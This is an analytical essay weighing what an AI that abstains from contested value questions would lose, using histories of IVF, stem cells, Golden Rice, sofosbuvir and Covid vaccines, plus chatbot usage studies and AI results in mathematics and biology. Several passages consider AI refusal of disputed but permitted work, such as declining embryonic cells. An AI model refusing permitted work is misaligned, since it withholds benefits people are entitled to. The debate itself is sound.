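The dispute over IVF was mostly about the means. Leon Kass wrote in 1971 that it would expose a future child to unknown risks to which the child could not consent. The Catholic Church rejects IVF because it separates conception from sex and because clinics usually discard some embryos. There was also some doubt about how important it was to treat infertility. Britain's Medical Research Council turned down Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed IVF, when they applied for funding in 1971. It worried about safety, but it also considered infertility less urgent than limiting population growth.

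Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money. In the United States, federal rules required an ethics board to review any grant for IVF research. The government let the board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it, so IVF research got no federal money for more than a decade. Private clinics went ahead, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, about three and a half years after Louise Brown.

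Nobody seems to have measured the harm from these refusals, but a rough calculation is possible. IVF has grown from a handful of births a year to about half a million. If all of that growth had come later, each year of delay would have meant about half a million fewer IVF children by today, because the total would be missing the most recent year's births. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because private money replaced most of what governments withheld and American clinics could learn from British ones.

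Most of the opposition to IVF faded. In 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that it was morally acceptable. But the disagreement about embryos remained, and in February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful-death law. Several clinics stopped treating patients, and within three weeks the legislature passed a law to protect the clinics.

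### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to grow replacement tissue for people with Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injuries. The size of the benefit is still unknown because these treatments are mostly in trials.

People disputed embryonic stem cell research because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos a few days old, but hardly anyone objected to the goal of curing Parkinson's disease. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, of which only about twenty proved usable. While the limit was in place, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, and laboratories in countries such as Britain kept working. President Barack Obama lifted the limit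 in March 2009.

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto found another method, turning ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Scientists did the same with human cells a year later. In April 2025 Nature published two small trials of treatments for Parkinson's disease. A North American team treated twelve patients with cells grown from embryonic stem cells, and a Japanese team treated seven with cells made by Yamanaka's method. Neither team found serious harm from the cells.

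Yamanaka's team found the genes that turn adult cells into stem cells partly by studying what makes embryonic stem cells special, and other scientists judged the new cells by comparing them with embryonic ones. A value-conservative AI would have worked on this undisputed method from the start, but if it had refused to use embryonic cells, it might have taken much longer to develop it.

The restriction surely slowed some American laboratories for seven and a half years, but nobody knows how many patients lost a treatment as a result. Countries with looser rules did not have widely used treatments by 2009 either, so the main obstacle was probably scientific.

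### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Too little vitamin A can blind children and make them more likely to die of infections. IRRI, which helped develop the rice, says it could supply 30 to 50% of the average requirement where people eat rice at nearly every meal.

Nobody in the dispute over Golden Rice wants children to go without vitamin A. Opponents object to genetic modification and fear for traditional varieties of rice, and some worry about who will own the seed. Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023) reports their argument that the Philippines already has other crops with more beta-carotene. The disagreement is therefore about how to provide vitamin A, how the gains would be divided, and what the consequences would be.

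In the Philippines, such a dispute stopped a finished product. The state rice institute, PhilRice, applied for field trials in February 2017, and opponents sent a joint protest within six weeks, according to the Court of Appeals ruling (2024). Regulators approved commercial planting in July 2021. In October 2022 fourteen petitioners, including Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG, went to the Supreme Court, which passed the case to the Court of Appeals.

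In April 2024 the Philippine appeals court revoked the permit for the genetically modified rice. *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, an Agence France-Presse report in TRT World, quotes the court's view that "conflicting scientific views" led to potentially severe threats to people and the environment. The court barred commercial planting until government agencies proved that the rice was safe. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat. More research might settle whether the rice harms other plants, but a court that has to rule before then must choose how much proof to demand, and that choice depends on values that people dispute.

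PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. By December 2025, even government projects to support Golden Rice had stopped, according to the US Department of Agriculture report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In 2026, the case was still pending and no country was growing the rice commercially (Olvera, *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard*, 2026). Bangladesh has yet to decide on an application pending since 2017.

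Yet Filipino farmers grow genetically modified maize on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026) reports that regulators approved another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc, in May 2026. MASIPAG wants that permit suspended too. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, MASIPAG's spokesman warns that corporations will own the seeds that replace traditional ones, and the network argues that poor nutrition comes from poverty and low wages. PhilRice, a public body, owns the new variety, which weakens the argument about corporate ownership but not the one about poverty.

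Estimates of the harm differ widely. According to Resource's *Ban on gmos has a high price* (2015), the economist Justus Wesseler calculated that India's refusal had already caused the loss of 1.4 million life-years. Abi Olvera, a researcher at an AI policy organisation, estimates that delay killed about 106,000 children in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024 and blinded two to four times as many. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) blames Greenpeace and its allies for all of these deaths.

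Olvera publishes her whole calculation, so its weak points are easy to check. She assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives storage, although a study she cites measured about 13% after ten weeks. Using that figure in her formula lowers the total to about 40,000. Her inputs also imply that vitamin A deficiency caused more than 100,000 child deaths in India alone in 2021, while the Global Burden of Disease project put the worldwide figure for that year at about 17,000. If the project's figure is right, her total is several times too high.

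Her model also assumes that the rice was ready in 2005 and that only opposition kept it from farmers. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover disagreed. In *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016), Stone says the rice had not succeeded in test plots, where it yielded less than varieties farmers already grew. Activists had destroyed one of many plots. In *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered critics of their work on India by repeating that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

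Stone and Glover's account is more convincing for the years before 2017, when PhilRice had not yet applied for a permit. The dispute did stop the rice after the 2024 ruling, but that loss is much smaller. By Olvera's figures, the Philippines would avoid about 130 deaths a year if all its home-grown rice were Golden Rice, or at most 325 in the two and a half years since the ruling. Three-quarters of the 106,000 deaths she counts are in India, which the Philippine court does not govern, though its ruling may have discouraged other countries.

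### Sofosbuvir

The US Food and Drug Administration approved sofosbuvir in December 2013. Taken with other drugs, usually for about twelve weeks, it cures more than nine in ten people with hepatitis C, a virus that slowly damages the liver. Older treatments could take a year of injections and failed in about half of patients.

The dispute over the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was almost entirely about how to divide its benefits. Its maker, Gilead, charged $84,000 for a course of treatment in the United States. In 2014, the pharmacologist Andrew Hill and his colleagues estimated that a course would cost $68 to $136 to manufacture. Gilead argued that a cure was cheaper than years of care or a liver transplant. It had also paid about $11 billion for the company that developed the drug, and investors fund such work because they expect high prices.

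Patients waited while governments and insurers argued with Gilead over the price of its hepatitis C drug. A study of 42 state Medicaid programmes, which insure poor Americans, found that about three-quarters paid for the drug only if a patient's liver already had advanced scarring. A Senate investigation found that Medicaid spent more than $1 billion on the drug in 2014 and treated fewer than 2.4% of enrollees with the disease. Rationing by severity seems fair when a drug is scarce, but here the limit was money.

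Egypt, which had one of the highest hepatitis C infection rates in the world, negotiated a price of about $900 a course in 2014 and then bought cheaper local versions. It screened about 50 million people in 2018 and 2019 and offered free treatment. Bargaining over price made this possible, and an AI could have advised Egypt's negotiators without deciding what a fair price was.

WHO estimated that hepatitis C killed about 242,000 people in 2022, and that only a fifth of those infected had received the new drugs by then. The price dispute explains only some of those deaths, because just a third or so of infected people knew they had the virus, and even free drugs do not help people who have not been diagnosed. In the United States, the problem has continued after the worst of the price dispute, and senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Van Hollen proposed a national treatment programme in 2025.

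### Covid-19 vaccines

Companies developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million if deaths missing from official Covid counts are included. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), who made more cautious assumptions about how deadly infections were and how well the vaccines worked, estimated that vaccination had prevented 2.5 million deaths by late 2024 and saved 14.8 million life-years, or about six years for each person saved. The highest estimate of deaths prevented is almost eight times the lowest, even though the vaccines are among the most closely studied technologies.

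Rich countries bought most of the early doses of Covid-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while many rich countries were offering third ones. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more deaths would have been prevented if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by the end of that year. India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization in October 2020 to suspend patents on the vaccines, but its members did not agree to a limited waiver until June 2022. Any harm from that delay fell mostly on people who could not vote in the countries that blocked the original proposal.

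People also argued about how COVID-19 vaccines were made and whether to require them. Some objected to vaccines whose makers had used cells descended from fetuses aborted decades earlier, though the Vatican judged those vaccines acceptable in December 2020. Many more objected to compulsory vaccination. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested, but allowed a mandate for many health workers. These arguments affected who got vaccinated but did not delay the vaccines' development.

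The dispute intensified after the emergency. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines give the body's cells instructions to make a harmless piece of a virus, and manufacturers can redesign them quickly when a new virus appears. Kennedy said they did not protect well against infections such as Covid and flu, while many scientists said he was ignoring the evidence that they prevent severe illness and death. This dispute over facts stopped the work, and political loyalties affected which facts people believed.

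The harm done by the cancellation depends on whether another pandemic comes. Suppose, as a guess, that a pandemic like Covid has a 2% chance of starting each year and that losing the projects would delay the next vaccine by one month. Watson's estimate works out at 1.2 million deaths prevented a month, so the expected loss is 24,000 lives a year, or about 1,100 with Ioannidis's estimate. Other organisations can take up some of the work. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines, agreed to put up to $54 million into a large trial of Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu, after the US government had cancelled its support.

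### What people argued about

| Technology | Goal | Means | Shares | Consequences | Did the benefit wait? | Cost of delay or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | Agreed | Coercion | Who funds it | Virus stocks | No | Lost trust, not measured |
| Green Revolution | Agreed | Few disputes | Regions that gained little | Water, chemicals, land | No | $83 trillion, had it come ten years later |
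| IVF | Partly disputed | Embryos, risk to the child | Price | Few disputes | Public money did, private clinics did not | Up to 500,000 births for each year of delay |
| Embryonic stem cells | Agreed | Destroying embryos | Few disputes | Few disputes | Partly | Unknown |
| Golden Rice | Agreed | Genetic modification | Control of seed | Traditional varieties | Yes | From a few hundred deaths to 106,000 |
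| Sofosbuvir | Agreed | Few disputes | Price, rationing | Few disputes | For those who could not pay | Part of 242,000 deaths a year |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Agreed | Mandates, cell lines | Doses, patents | Safety fears | Development did not, delivery did | About 600,000 deaths in 2021 from unequal coverage |

Of the seven cases, only IVF involved a dispute about the goal, and it was a minor one over whether treating infertility was urgent. Cochlear implants for deaf children, which are not among the seven, are a clearer example of such a dispute. Most of the seven cases involved disputes about the means and about how the benefits were shared.

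When a dispute was about means, people could usually work around it. Edwards and Steptoe found a private donor, stem cell scientists found a way to obtain the cells without embryos, and California's voters replaced some of the federal money. Golden Rice is the exception, because its opponents objected to the genetic modification that made it useful, and nobody has shown that ordinary breeding can produce a rice grain rich in beta-carotene.

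Disputes over how to share a technology's benefits seldom stopped anyone from developing it, but they stopped many people from getting it. The largest measured losses of life came from how existing drugs and vaccines were divided. An AI that did only the science and left prices to people would have prevented none of those losses, whether it was value-conservative or less cautious. Faster bargaining, like Egypt's, would have helped most.

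IVF fits the common view that opposition fades once people see the benefit. Parents can hold an IVF baby, and people who disapprove of the method need not use it. But opposition to Covid vaccines grew after they had saved millions of lives. Vaccinated people who survived cannot know that the vaccine saved them, and mandates apply to people who object. Smallpox vaccination had the same difficulty, but everyone could see its benefit once the disease disappeared.

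If this explanation is right, people will probably accept a drug that cures a patient's cancer sooner than a drug that healthy people take for decades to slow ageing. The second drug may do more good, but the people who take it won't be able to tell whether it saved them from a heart attack.

### Technologies missing from the list

People built all seven of these technologies and many wanted them, which may be why so few of the disputes were about the goal. A history of technologies that people rejected at the start would contain more disputes about goals, but very little data for estimating benefits. Human cloning, for example, has been a serious possibility since Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries have banned it. Nobody has pursued it openly, so there are no trials or patients from which to estimate a benefit.

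The list also leaves out cases where caution turned out to be right, and looking only at technologies that worked makes every delay seem like a loss. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker provided better evidence of safety. In countries that had approved it, mothers who had taken the drug gave birth to more than 10,000 children with serious malformations. Kelsey lacked evidence and was not avoiding a value dispute, but an AI that overrode her would have done great harm.

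In all seven cases, people and institutions made the decisions, and they did not all decide the same way. When one government refused to pay, a donor, a state or another country often paid instead. But if a few AI systems did most of the world's medical research and all abstained from the same disputed method, scientists in the position of Edwards and Steptoe in 1971 might have nobody else to ask.

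## How often AI systems in use now meet value questions

AI systems played little part in creating the seven technologies above. Since then, people have started sending chatbots billions of messages a day, and AI systems have begun to produce scientific results. This record is short, but it gives some idea of how often value questions come up in AI systems' work and who answers them.

### What people ask chatbots

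Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. In June 2025, practical guidance made up 29% of messages, about a third of it tutoring, while information and writing made up 24% each and computer programming 4.2%, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A Harvard Business Review article had called therapy and companionship the main use of generative AI, but it relied on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, according to the newsletter forklightning. People probably post more about emotional conversations than about routine tasks such as correcting emails.

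A conversation's topic is a poor guide to whether it raises a value question. "How do I explain fractions to my son?" and "Should I punish my son for lying?" could both count as practical guidance. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer measure. The study randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of February 2025. A Claude model judged whether each reply rested mainly on facts or needed a good deal of interpretation. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) judged to need interpretation. Human reviewers checked a sample of the model's judgements and agreed with 94% of them.

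So in a little under half of the conversations, the reply could have reflected a value judgement, but far fewer would have divided people. A cover letter, for example, needs interpretation because there are many ways to write one, but other people don't mind which version the applicant sends. The values Huang and colleagues found most often in Claude's replies were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which hardly anyone opposes.

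The researchers also recorded how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. The last column of the table converts their figures into shares of all 700,000 conversations.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 4.2% |
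| Reframing | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| User expressed no clear values | 35.7% | 15.7% |

Claude resisted its users in about 2.4% of all conversations, but this figure doesn't measure how often contested questions came up, because strong resistance mostly came when someone wanted harmful or explicit material, such as hacking techniques, and most people would probably side with Claude there. Reframing, in which Claude acknowledged a concern and suggested another way of looking at it, is a better sign of a contested question. It was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user's friends might well disagree with one another.

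Supportive replies can also involve contested questions. If a user asks for a speech in favour of lower immigration and Claude writes it, the conversation counts as support, although many people would object to the speech. A value-conservative AI could still write it without taking a side, provided it would write the opposite speech just as readily.

Huang and colleagues begin their paper with a student who asks an AI for career advice. To reply, the AI has to weigh financial security, personal fulfilment and her family's expectations, and informed people would weigh these differently. But the AI can lay out the options and ask her what matters most to her. This takes only a few seconds. In the formula from the first section, the share of benefit that people recover by deciding for themselves is then close to 1, so almost nothing is lost when the AI leaves the decision to her. Many of the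 value questions people bring to chatbots seem to be like this, because the person asking is also the one who has to live with the answer.

These figures describe older models and cover only Claude's free and Pro plans, so they leave out most business use. Claude models also did the classifying, which may have biased the results toward finding the helpfulness that Anthropic trained into them.

### Why a share of conversations is not a share of value

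A count of conversations gives a corrected email the same weight as advice about chemotherapy. Suppose that a share *q* of conversations turns on a contested question, and that each of these matters *k* times as much as an ordinary one. The share of all value that lies in contested conversations is

$$S = \frac{qk}{qk + (1-q)}$$

If 2% of conversations are contested and are worth the same on average as the others, they account for 2% of the total value. If they are worth ten times as much, they account for 17%, and if they are worth 50 times as much, they account for about half. Nobody knows the actual ratio. Value can also be concentrated in uncontested work, since one good lead on an enzyme may be worth more than a million cover letters.

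The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate how much money people would want in exchange for giving up generative AI, and concluded that it was worth at least $97 billion to Americans in 2024. Their method counts only what users gain. It would include any value a student places on having a chatbot write her essay, but not the harm her teacher sees in it.

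Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Decisions at work often affect colleagues, customers or patients who are not in the conversation. If much of ChatGPT's economic value comes from decision support, value questions probably matter more than the list of topics suggests.

### Asking a chatbot about health

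A single conversation about health can matter a great deal. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults surveyed in June 2026 use chatbots for health, and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms. Similar shares use them to understand lab results, treatments or what a doctor has told them, and 22% use them because they cost little or nothing.

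Most of these uses involve facts. A patient asking what a high creatinine level means raises no conflict over values. But 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, a decision that depends on money, risk and how much worry a person can tolerate. Again, the choice is mostly the patient's, so an AI can explain the risks and let her decide.

Nearly all people who use chatbots for health information call it at least somewhat helpful, and 47% call it extremely or very helpful. These ratings are better evidence about convenience than about health, because someone whose chatbot missed an early cancer may not know it yet.

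People disagree much more about emotional support. Among all adults, 39% think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, 19% think the reverse, and about three in ten are unsure. Among adults under 30, 49% think chatbots do more to hurt and 23% think they do more to help, although this group is more likely than older adults to report using chatbots for emotional support. Nearly everyone wants fewer people to be lonely, so this is partly a factual dispute that better studies could narrow. But some people may think a chatbot's company does not cure loneliness even if the user feels better, and studies of mood would not change their minds.

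### A drug for scarred lungs

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as a target and to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks it. In a phase 2a trial, an early test of safety and dose, doctors in China gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Nature Medicine published the results in June 2025. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after a full breath than at the start, while patients on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

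Only 18 patients took that dose, and the margins of error for the two groups overlapped, so the drug still needs a much larger trial. The company says it took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate drug. Testing the drug in people took several more years, which fits the argument that trials will slow medicine more than discovery will.

Rentosertib has caused no value dispute on the scale of Golden Rice or IVF. Nobody wants the lung scarring it is meant to treat, and the trial used ordinary methods with adult volunteers. A value-conservative AI could have done all of the AI's part of the work. If the drug works, people will probably argue about its price, as they did with sofosbuvir, but the AI's part will be over by then.

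### Seven hundred mathematical papers

Proving theorems ought to be even less contested than treating scarred lungs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallies the release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. It claims special cases of another 27% of the 372. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

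Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). On 26 October the company announced three more results. One was its model's proof that Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, though they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text.

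On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the next day, and every step passed.

Mathematicians have nevertheless argued about almost everything around these proofs, including the purpose of mathematics. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him technical difficulties in his own research, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that mathematics had never been only about proving results, and that its role was to build and understand structures. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026)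 summarises both views from a Financial Times article. Revue21's *Maths et IA* reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a letter saying that the aims of AI companies differ deeply from those of mathematicians. The autumn of 2026 brought enormous benefits if the purpose of mathematics is to know which statements are true, but much of the benefit has yet to arrive if the purpose is for people to understand why.

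Credit caused another dispute. In September OpenAI had published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the researchers' use of its products had helped to improve its models, though nobody has shown that their private work trained the model that found the proof. By November Alpöge was speaking as an employee of OpenAI's main competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Scientific American describes a simpler complaint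 about an earlier batch of ten results. One proof, about packing balls in high-dimensional space, depended on an argument that a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new.

OpenAI has also not released the model, and it published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve as well, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, nobody outside the company can judge what kinds of problems are hard for the model.

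The losses so far have fallen mainly on young researchers. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Buckmaster said that the October release had wiped out the entire research programmes of some early-career mathematicians, and that others now feared they had contributed to this by using AI tools. If these mathematicians stop sharing ideas, the field may lose some of the openness that supplied the models with mathematics.

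The AI did not have to answer a moral question to prove any of these theorems. OpenAI's staff chose when to publish and what to keep back, and they could have chosen differently with the same proofs. An AI that left such choices to people could therefore have done nearly all of this work, although Caraiani's objection concerns the goal of the work. An AI forbidden to cause disputed consequences would have proved nothing, because mathematicians object strongly to what is happening to their profession.

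### An enzyme system and two claims to it

The credit dispute in biology involves an enzyme system whose use nobody knows yet. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, a string of short DNA repeats sits beside the enzyme's gene and the gene for an unknown protein.

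The pattern resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use for defence. Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. The company says the system's function is unknown, and other scientists have not reviewed its preprint. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek* reports that Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then told the New York Times that his team had studied the enzyme system for four years. He said the team had regularly used Anthropic's models for three years and had given them important findings about the enzyme, but had not yet published. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's work. Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing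 the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biology team could not see records of those inputs.

Both accounts could be true. The lack of a publication is no evidence against a team that kept its discovery private, and different scientists often notice the same thing, as a Stanford group apparently did with a comparable system. But only Anthropic can inspect its training data, so Mestre can't check the answer he got. People agree on the goal of finding useful enzymes, while disagreeing about a fact and perhaps about what an AI company owes to scientists who show it unpublished work. An AI searching for enzymes would not have to settle either question.

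### Predicting cost instead of need

A computer can check a proof in Lean, but not whether people translated the right statement into Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the mismatch is probably harmless. In medicine, a mismatch between what people want and what they ask a machine to calculate has done harm.

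In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in Science about software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score based on how much it predicted their care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and the hospital offered help to those with the highest scores. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra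 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias could arise without anyone involved holding a view about race. Someone had to choose what the software should predict, and cost was easy to measure. Choosing cost also meant taking a position on whether such a programme should help those who need care most or those whose care costs most, and people may disagree about that. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

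A value-conservative AI could easily have missed this. If a hospital had told it to predict cost, the task would have looked like plain statistics, and the AI would have noticed no contested question to abstain from. Asking what the score was for would have taken a minute, but knowing to ask is harder. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the problem only because they compared the scores with a separate record of patients' illnesses.

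In 2021 American kidney specialists recommended a new formula for kidney function. The old formulas adjusted for race in a way that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which could delay their placement on the transplant list. The national transplant network later told hospitals to correct waiting times, and thousands of Black patients gained credit for time they had lost. A 2024 federal rule gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools that guide patient care. These steps deal with differences between groups that the law already protects. They help less with choices such as whether to rank patients by years of life saved or by present suffering, which could disadvantage people the law doesn't protect.

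### Electricity and first jobs

Some disputes are about the electricity AI uses and who pays for it. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. A 2025 state law had already made very large users bear more of the cost of connecting to the grid and allowed the operator to cut their power in an emergency. In the 13 eastern and midwestern states served wholly or partly by the grid operator PJM, households help pay suppliers to keep power plants available. PJM's independent monitor estimated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that suppliers received for this in 2025–26.

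People may disagree about whether households should pay for AI's use of the grid, and how large that use should be. Regulators can answer those questions without an AI's opinion. But the answers affect every use of AI, including the uncontested ones, because AI that searches for a cancer drug draws on the same electricity supply as AI that writes advertisements.

Studies of AI's effect on jobs have reached different results. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare American workers by age and occupation. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, and the gap was larger in later versions of the study. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the overall mix of American occupations was not changing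 much faster than it had after earlier technologies. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. If young workers in exposed jobs were 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would cut total employment by about a quarter of 1%, which would hardly show in national figures. Rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring also hit some of the same jobs at about the same time, so AI may not have caused all of the gap. This research also began with systems much weaker than the ones that now prove theorems.

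More data could settle much of the factual dispute, but not what society owes a graduate whose first job has disappeared while everyone else's software became cheaper. An AI can keep producing that software while people debate the question, but the graduate needs money for rent in the meantime.

### From today's systems to far more capable ones

People ask an AI for what they think it can do, and their requests change quickly. UNU reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Almost nobody asks a chatbot to slow their ageing or divide up the galaxies, because no chatbot can do either. If those choices hold most of the value at stake, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, today's conversations would not show it. The usage studies are therefore good evidence about ordinary use over the next year or two, but they provide almost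 no evidence about superintelligence.

The scientific results carry over to more capable AI better in one respect. People argued about credit, access and the effect on careers even when the work was a proof about prime numbers, and nothing suggests that a more capable AI would cause fewer such arguments. It would probably cause more of them at once. Mathematicians received 722 manuscripts in a single day and may need years to understand them. If a medical AI produced promising drugs at that rate, regulators and hospitals would face a similar backlog, and people would wait longer for benefits that nobody disputed.

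The same results may make the uncontested share of AI's benefits look larger than it will turn out to be. Labs can train a model on mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and people with different values can accept answers that can be checked. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, a value-conservative AI would give up little for now, because no AI yet does the contested work well. It would give up more as models improved at that work.

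A student who asks one of today's chatbots about her career also reads the reply and decides for herself, a safeguard that more capable systems may lack. The 950 agents that searched for enzymes worked for 21 hours and chose 20 genes out of 200,000 before people saw the choice. This did no harm, because hardly anyone minds which enzyme scientists study first. If the agents had been choosing which 20 diseases to work on, they would have answered a question that divides patients, governments and charities. A value-conservative agent would have to notice the disagreement, stop and ask, and somebody would have to be available to answer.
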